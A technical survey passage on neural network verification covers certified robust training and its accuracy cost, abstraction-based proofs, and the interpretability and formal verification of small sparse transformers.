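Step 2 is difficult because the solver has to compare the diagram with the whole network. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) say the method is limited to toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. They handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons by translating the neurons directly into diagrams.

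### Proving the abstraction separately

An abstract network can differ from the original and still be a sound abstraction, as long as the outputs it allows for each allowed input include the original's output. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the argument into two proofs that an independent program can check. One shows that the abstract network has the property being verified, and the other shows that the abstraction is sound. Together they prove the property for the original network.

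The abstraction removes neurons whose values barely change over the input set. In the paper's example, three hidden neurons lie in the intervals [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their weights on the output are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network deletes them and adds an unknown number from that interval to the output, which covers every contribution they can make over the input set.

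This is another form of the transfer condition. Replacing the three neurons with the constant −0.5 would change the output by at most 0.05, so d is 0.05. This bound can be computed with simple arithmetic because the abstraction comes from the network's own weights, whereas computing a bound for a separately trained surrogate would require a search. But deleting more active neurons widens the interval, and the bound holds only for the input set used to compute it.

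Two neurons remain in the example. They lie in [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2], with weights of −5 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −0.25 and 0.65. (The paper prints −0.05 to 0.45, which does not follow from these figures.) Negative outputs are the undesired ones, so intervals alone can't prove the property. A verifier that tracks the inputs shared by the two neurons might still succeed. The full procedure handles failures as follows:

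1. Verify the abstract network.
2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on that input. If the original fails too, report the counterexample.
3. If the original does not fail, restore some of the deleted neurons and return to step 1.
4. If the verifier proves the property, generate the two proofs and combine them.

In the worst case, the procedure restores every neuron and saves nothing.

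The checker receives the original network, the query and the abstract network. It confirms that the remaining weights match those in the original and recomputes the intervals, with exact arithmetic if necessary. This would catch bugs in both the verifier and the program that built the abstraction, which matters given the incorrect answers that Ladner and colleagues counted in the 2026 competition.

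Elboher and colleagues expect smaller abstract networks to give smaller proofs, because a proof records every case the verifier considered. But they describe their work as preliminary and report no measurements. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead shrinks proofs by deleting intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use.

### When faithful surrogates give different explanations

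Two surrogates can match a network equally well and still explain its decisions differently. Suppose a network approves a loan only if features a and b are both 1. Of 1,000 past applications, 990 have equal values for a and b, five have only a equal to 1, and five have only b equal to 1. A tree that tests only a and a tree that tests only b each disagree with the network on five applications, so both have a fidelity of 99.5%.

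For an applicant with a = b = 1, the smallest sufficient explanation is {a} according to the first tree and {b} according to the second. Both are wrong for the network, whose smallest sufficient explanation is {a, b}. Only the ten unusual applications can reveal this error, and they barely affect fidelity. Correlated features are common in real data, so a surrogate's explanation may depend more on how the tree-learning algorithm breaks ties than on how the network computes its output.

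Like the trained masks described earlier, a surrogate's explanation can still serve as a first guess, which a verifier can check against the network with one query. In the loan example, the verifier would find a counterexample for {a} and another for {b}, and would prove that {a, b} is sufficient.

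## Measuring the accuracy lost

Every method described so far reduces accuracy somewhat, but researchers have measured the loss against very different baselines. A fair comparison uses an ordinary network with the same architecture, trained on the same data with as much computation and tuning. It also splits the loss into parts, because each part has a different remedy.

### Splitting the loss

Three networks with the same architecture are enough: one trained normally, one trained on attacked images, and one trained for certification. Then

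clean accuracy lost = (ordinary − adversarial) + (adversarial − certified).

The first part of the loss is the accuracy lost by making the network robust, since adversarial training is not designed to make robustness provable. The second part is the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable.

The verifier's own limits appear in a different comparison. For any network,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

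and the gap between the two ends is the share of images left undecided by loose bounds or timeouts.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained all three kinds of network using the CNN7 architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network used in most papers on certified training. The table gives the results for ordinary training, EDAC (a strong form of adversarial training) and MTL-IBP. Tiny ImageNet consists of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

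| Data and radius | Ordinary: clean | EDAC: clean | EDAC: under attack | MTL-IBP: clean | MTL-IBP: under attack | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.51% | 95.02% | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% | 72.42% | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% | 42.48% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% | 33.16% | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

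On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, making networks robust lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, and making that robustness provable lowered it by another 10.4. At 8/255 the drops were 12.3 and 24.7 points. Provability accounted for between two thirds and nine tenths of the loss on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. It also lowered accuracy under attack by about 5 to 6 points, so the certified networks were probably less robust than those that could not be verified.

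The undecided share of the MTL-IBP networks was small, at 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and less than one point elsewhere. For the adversarially trained networks, nearly everything was undecided. Mao and colleagues put their certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are compatible with a true share of provable images of up to about 26%. Even so, most of the accuracy lost to provability comes from the limits of current verifiers, and a verifier that could handle adversarially trained networks would recover much of it.

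The undecided share also depends on the verifier. For the MTL-IBP network that De Palma and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list 51.35% of images as certified by bounds without splitting and 63.24% by branch and bound. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. A paper that uses only an incomplete verifier can therefore overstate the loss by about 12 points at the smaller radius, but by less than one point at the larger one.

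Even a careful comparison on CNN7 leaves out the accuracy lost by using such a small network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An engineer who chooses CNN7 so that a verifier can handle it gives up almost 9 points of accuracy before certified training begins.

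Clean accuracy also doesn't measure changes in how well a network handles unusual inputs. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as added stripes. Certified networks often kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones, but they failed when the brightness changed.

### Whole trade-off curves

Each certified-training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so testing a single network gives little information about the method. Two papers can rank the same methods differently because they compare them at different points on the trade-off.

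Kaulen and colleagues compared whole curves instead. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 CNN7 networks, using an automatic search that chose new settings based on earlier trials. The search varied all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the weights in the loss. It scored networks with quick incomplete verifiers. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on the best ones, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and kept each network that no other network from the same method beat on both measures. These networks form the method's Pareto front.

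The table shows both ends and the middle of each front. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26%, 54.29% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49%, 54.13% | 77.69%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10%, 60.03% | 81.96%, 64.11% | 79.90%, 64.49% |
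| | MTL-IBP | 81.54%, 62.82% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 79.10%, 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20%, 28.33% | 56.87%, 32.83% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43%, 28.72% | 55.11%, 33.77% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12%, 28.68% | 58.12%, 31.55% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82%, 32.55% | 55.03%, 34.72% | 51.87%, 35.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24%, 20.79% | 32.12%, 21.60% | 31.92%, 21.82% |
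| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38%, 20.71% | 31.21%, 20.96% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27%, 23.13% | 42.10%, 27.42% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80%, 30.45% | – | 39.75%, 30.67% |

At either end of a curve, a small gain in one kind of accuracy often comes with a larger loss in the other. With SABR at 2/255, moving from the clean end to the middle lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1. Moving on to the other end lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. Reporting only the highest certified accuracy can therefore make certified training look more harmful than it has to be. SABR's middle network is 9.3 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary CNN7. The MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* is 12.5 points less accurate than the CNN7, and its certified accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than that of SABR's middle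 network.

At 8/255, even the most accurate network on any of the curves is 29 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, and it is certified on just 28% of the images.

### Under-tuned methods and stalled progress

The next table compares previously published networks with networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their own fronts. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

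| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84, 52.85 → 71.40, 55.54 | 48.94, 34.97 → 52.59, 35.09 | 25.92, 17.87 → 34.24, 20.79 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52, 53.97 → 76.78, 59.86 | 46.29, 33.38 → 55.11, 33.77 | 25.62, 17.93 → 32.38, 20.71 |
| SABR | 79.24, 62.84 → 81.96, 64.11 | 52.38, 35.13 → 54.93, 34.96 | 28.85, 20.46 → 40.61, 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11, 63.24 → 79.95, 63.99 | 53.35, 35.44 → 55.29, 34.49 | 37.56, 26.09 → 39.80, 30.45 |

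Much of the accuracy loss in the older papers was therefore avoidable. The largest gain was SABR's on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose by almost 12 points and certified accuracy by more than 8. CROWN-IBP's gains on CIFAR-10 are partly due to a newer architecture, CNN7, which the published networks did not use.

Poor tuning had hurt the older methods most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP's published lead over CROWN-IBP there was 9.3 points of certified accuracy, but after tuning, the two methods' best networks were 3.7 points apart. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP needed a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the verified loss, which recent papers had dropped. Training at a larger radius than the one tested also helped. For example, SABR's middle network at 2/255 was trained at 1.5 times that radius.

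Bugs explain some of the rest. Mao and colleagues had already found published code that handled batch normalisation incorrectly. By fixing this and tuning each method, they improved certified accuracy in almost every setting.

Progress at large radii has stalled. At 8/255, the best certified accuracies of the four methods lie within one point of each other, and IBP, which dates from 2018, is only 0.4 points behind MTL-IBP. Retraining with the same settings but different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so this difference may be noise. On MNIST at 0.3, tuned IBP reached 94.00% and MTL-IBP 93.73%. At 2/255, however, the newer methods lead IBP by 8.6 points.

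### Tuning on the test set

Researchers usually choose settings based on results on the test images. The reported accuracy is then too high, because some settings suit those images by luck. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, and then measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They set aside 20% of the training images, chose the settings on those, and tested the resulting networks on the test set.

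The curves tuned on the test set were better than the properly tuned ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers had substantially overstated how well certified networks generalise. Part of the drop may instead be due to less training data, if the properly tuned networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images.

All the certified-training figures in the tables above come from networks whose settings were tuned on the test set, so a new network trained with the same care will probably do somewhat worse. An engineer should choose the settings on images held out from the training data, then retrain on all the training data and use the test set only once.

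### Verification time

The measurements require substantial computing time. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search for settings took 96 hours for IBP and 237 for MTL-IBP on one graphics processor. Verifying the networks on the fronts then took 226 hours for IBP, 752 for CROWN-IBP, 1,311 for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. With 10,000 test images per network, verification averaged about 20 hours for each IBP network and 130 for each MTL-IBP network. For MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, the search took longer than verification, at 1,577 hours compared with 208.

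Shorter time limits greatly reduced the verification time. With 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000, verification at 2/255 fell to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR, and the same networks mostly stayed on the fronts. These hours amount to a reduction by a factor of 6 to 7, though Kaulen and colleagues describe it as more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds roughly halved the time. A short limit slightly lowers certified accuracy, so it makes sense to use one for choosing between networks and a long one for the final figure.

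Faster verifiers would do more to save computing time than to improve accuracy. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, sped up branch and bound by splitting several neurons at once and skipping the cases in between. This cut average time by 17% to 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries. Since a tenfold longer time limit changed the curves little, a speedup of this size would allow few additional images to be verified.

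### Whether the loss is avoidable

Some loss is unavoidable if classes overlap. If a blurry photograph could show either a cat or a dog, any classifier will be wrong on some photographs like it. Requiring robustness makes the problem worse. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it cannot be robust and correct on both images.

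In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to calculate the resulting limit. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. They showed that moving every input by a random amount within ε never lowers this error. A classifier that is correct everywhere within ε of an input is also correct at the moved input, so the Bayes error on the moved inputs limits robustness. On the synthetic Chan dataset, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66% when ε was 0.15, so no classifier can have a certified accuracy above about 90.3%.

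Their headline result is a stronger limit, 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it is not valid because its formula starts from inputs that have already moved by up to ε and requires the classifier to withstand a further change of ε. If the limit were valid, certified training, at 64.6%, would have almost no room to improve.

Suppose, for example, that two classes are equally common, that the input is always 0 for one and 2.1 for the other, and that ε = 1. A threshold at 1.05 classifies every allowed input correctly, so the robust accuracy is 100%. The formula wrongly gives a limit of 55%, because it allows an input that has already moved from 0 to 1 to move again to 2, which belongs to the other class.

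The experiments also suggest that the 67.49% limit is too low. A network that Mao and colleagues trained on attacked images was 72.41% accurate under a strong attack at the same radius. Its true robust accuracy could be lower because the attack may have missed some counterexamples, but the attack would have had to miss them on almost 5% of all test images for the limit to hold. Zhang and Sun also had to estimate the distribution of the images from a limited sample, and such estimates are very unreliable when each image has 3,072 values.

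*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker guarantee, under which networks have to withstand most changes instead of all of them. Class overlap still limits their accuracy, but only as much as it would under a full guarantee at a much smaller radius.

The method of proof sets a separate limit. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no network can classify certain non-trivial datasets in a way that interval arithmetic can verify. This matters less at small radii, where much of the verification uses branch and bound. Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. Networks trained for large radii had much tighter bounds, so the limits of interval arithmetic may partly explain the stall at 8/255.

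Larger networks and more data help adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 300 million generated images. The best certified accuracy at this radius in the tables above is 35.74%. Overlapping classes cannot explain a gap this large unless the attacks missed many counterexamples.

Their trend predicts that accuracy on attacked images will plateau near 90%, and they estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 processors. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on these images. The attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a network that labels them differently may be correct.

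It is much less clear that larger networks help certified training with intervals. Kaulen and colleagues tried a version of CNN7 with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer, and it did very well across the curve. But more than half of the best SABR networks still used the standard CNN7. The 300-second time limit may have favoured smaller networks.

Adversarially trained networks can also help as teachers. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained certified networks to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. This significantly improved the trade-off, and the students had much higher certified accuracy than their teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* instead matches the teacher's class probabilities. In the same setup, this raised certified accuracy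 by up to 5.4 points over matching features. The paper reports record certified accuracy on several benchmarks, so the curves above may no longer be the best available. De Palma still describes the loss of clean accuracy from making networks provable as significant.

Some images seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues found 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images on which none of six certified networks could be proved robust at a perturbation radius of 0.3. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero. The best adversarially trained network also failed under attack on about 5% of the images, so certified training has little left to gain on this benchmark.

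### The families side by side

The table gives one network from each family. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the closest available baseline.

| Family | Data and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty (Xiao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 61.12% | 45.93% | 64.64%, same training without the penalty |
| Certified training (SABR, Kaulen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 81.96% | 64.11% | 91.27%, ordinary training |
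| Binarized (Jia and Rinard) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 47.35% | 30.49% | 61.41%, ReLU network with the same layers |
| Lipschitz-bounded (Chiron and colleagues, L = 4) | CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 36/255 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 93.0%, ordinary training |
| Additive (Refaeli and colleagues) | Heart Disease, no radius | 83.61% | Not measured | 86.89%, unrestricted network |

The first and third baselines had already lost accuracy to adversarial training, and the ReLU network in the third row was also trained with a stability penalty. The losses of 3.5 and 14 points in those rows therefore leave out the accuracy lost in making a network robust, which the 9.3 points for certified training include.

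The first row also dates from 2018 and the second from 2026. Much of the 21-point difference in their clean accuracy may come from a better architecture and far more tuning, so it is weak evidence about the effect of stability penalties. Nobody has tuned stability penalties with a search like the one Kaulen and colleagues ran.

The radius in the Lipschitz row, 36/255, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image, while the per-pixel limit of 2/255 applies to each value separately. Neither guarantee implies the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 111/255, three times the radius. But the radius allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the per-pixel limit forbids.

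The additive row is the least comparable with the others because its guarantee concerns the size of explanations and its loss of 3.3 points is a difference of only two patients.

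## Applying the same ideas to language models

The networks compared above sort images or rows of a table into a few classes. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Sparse training works on small language models and makes parts of them much easier to understand. Current language models are a type of network called a transformer, but formal proofs have so far covered only small transformers that don't write text.

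A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Some layers are small feed-forward networks (MLPs) that process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

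### Training a transformer with almost no connections

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by finding its circuits, the small parts that carry out particular tasks. This is hard in ordinary language models because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with nearly all weights equal to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. This sparsity is meant to help people understand the network, whereas Xiao and colleagues had used sparse weights to help a solver.

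After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and they read at most 256 tokens. They learned only from Python code, some of it deliberately simple.

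Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each have two possible next tokens, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it.
2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text. This is called mean ablation.
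3. Train the switches, leaving the weights alone, to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes still on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

A circuit is sufficient here if the model can still do the task with everything else frozen, and necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins the model's performance. The circuits passed both tests. This kind of sufficiency resembles the fixed-baseline kind described earlier because it tests only one replacement value for each node inside the network, rather than all possible values.

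The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts its training text. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks the circuits further but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. Gao and colleagues could not scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

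Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the most capable models. They hope instead for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

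### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. The first is positive for both kinds of quote, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, and its query is always positive.

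Suppose there are 20 tokens so far, the key is 1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 8. The scores are 8 for the quote and 0 for the other 19 tokens, so softmax gives the quote a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 19), or about 0.99. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs about +0.99 or −0.99, and the model closes the string with the matching quote. These numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is the one Gao and colleagues found. This task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the main components and the rest of the network.

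Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket over 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than an ablation test on the original task.

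Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen tasks whose circuits looked simple. The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the quote circuit, with 283 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

### Bridges to an existing model

Since nobody is likely to deploy such an inefficient model, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss is lower when hybrids that run partly on each model make the same predictions as the dense model.

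In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and passed the change through a bridge into a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The sparse model is a surrogate for the dense model, and without a proven bound on how far the two differ, it can provide evidence about the dense model but not a guarantee.

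### Whether pruning finds the real mechanism

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but pruning could produce circuits that the model did not use. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

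A second test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned the model on opposite-gender prompts and then tested prompts where both names had the same gender. The full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero.

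Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The problem could therefore be milder with the original method. The criticism is about pruning and doesn't settle whether sparse training itself is useful. But a small circuit with a low task loss is not enough to show how the model works.

### Explaining single weights

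In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python rules describing those places. A rule counts as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would pass.

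For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens recovered all the lost performance, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none.

The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights with a good rule. The last column counts only rules that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
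|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models have a large advantage, which becomes clearer on new text, but at least 85% of their non-zero weights still have no reliable rule. About 98% to 99% of the parameters in the sparse models are zero, which is the only reason Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can say that the great majority have an explanation. Their rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Some explanations may be missing because of the method, since its rules rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens.

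### Other sparse models

Mechanistic interpretability in general is difficult to apply to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists scalability among the field's open problems.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes the activations sparse instead of the weights. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active for any one token. Their five-layer model was trained on children's stories. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. They estimate that a layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to 8. That would be a much smaller penalty than weight sparsity imposes, but they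 measured it only on small models. They found their circuits by setting the other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection may apply to them too.

Sparse training may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse as those found with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into simpler features.

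### Turning an explanation into a proof

All of these tests run the model on sampled text, so they prove nothing about other inputs. The bracket circuit worked on the task it came from, but the model still failed on longer lists. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how an explanation can support a proof that covers every input.

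Researchers trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 parameters. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower whole number, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 10, 20, 31, 30, it gives 31 a weight of about 0.77 and 30 most of the rest, so the model outputs 31.

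There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. If the model is correct on certain simpler inputs, with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, it must also be correct on the original input. For the input 5, 20, 40, 12, the simpler ones include 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. The number of combinations to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64³) instead of the fourth power (64⁴).

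Even shorter proofs rely on the head attending more to larger numbers. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for their effect. They also bound different parts of the model separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together, as in interval arithmetic. A correction that moves shared terms from one part to another reduces this error. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

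| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Group small numbers and bound parts separately, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five points lower. The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so Gross and colleagues suggest using such bounds to grade explanations.

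Small, unexplained differences between a model's weights and their approximations are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. When Gross and colleagues approximated each weight matrix separately, the worst-case error of the combined approximations was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They expect similar problems in deeper networks. Weight-sparse training might help, because a weight of exactly zero leaves no small error to bound. Gao and colleagues trained such models but did not try to prove anything about them.

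*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound on accuracy. The speedup is modest, and these networks are not transformers.

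### What verifiers have proved about transformers

Most other proofs about transformers concern local robustness in small classifiers, such as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, which had fewer than 80,000 parameters. General verification tools often don't support transformers. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds support for graph networks and video classifiers, but its list of supported layers does not include attention.

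Attention is difficult to verify partly because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a query q and a key k each lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses linear bounds has to bound the product q·k from above with a plane. The plane q − k + 1 is a valid upper bound, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. The plane k − q + 1 is exact at that point but has the same error at q = −1 and k = 1.

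In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the smaller of the two planes as a formula containing a ReLU, so that they can use existing bounds for ReLUs. They tested ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a small version of BERT. On most of the 1,400 queries, their bounds were tighter than those of the previous best method, though slower to compute. They still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

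Softmax causes a separate problem because each weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. If the verifier has a separate interval for each score, the worst case puts every score at one end of its interval. With 128 tokens there are 2¹²⁸ such combinations, but sorting the tokens by their effect on the result leaves only 129 to check.

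On small models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 patches, this raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8% at a radius of 0.03. With all ten digits, the share was only 1.2%. In a test on artificial data, the share proved robust fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. The softmax bound is already the tightest possible for the intervals used, so improving these figures requires tracking how the scores vary together.

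### Long inputs and missing specifications

Even if a verifier could handle attention exactly, the number of possible inputs would remain a problem. OpenAI's sparse models use 2,048 tokens and take up to 256 at a time, which allows about 10⁸⁴⁷ full-length inputs. Gross and colleagues used inputs of four numbers in their main experiments because that was the longest length for which they could check every case, although they also tried their method on models with other input lengths. When a model generates text, each new token also becomes part of the next input, so a verifier would have to follow the effects over many steps, as it does for a controller.

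Sampling avoids this growth. NNV3's probabilistic mode works for any architecture and takes little more computation than running the network on the samples. But its guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and an attacker can deliberately pick an unusual prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to automata, simpler machines whose behaviour mathematicians understand well.

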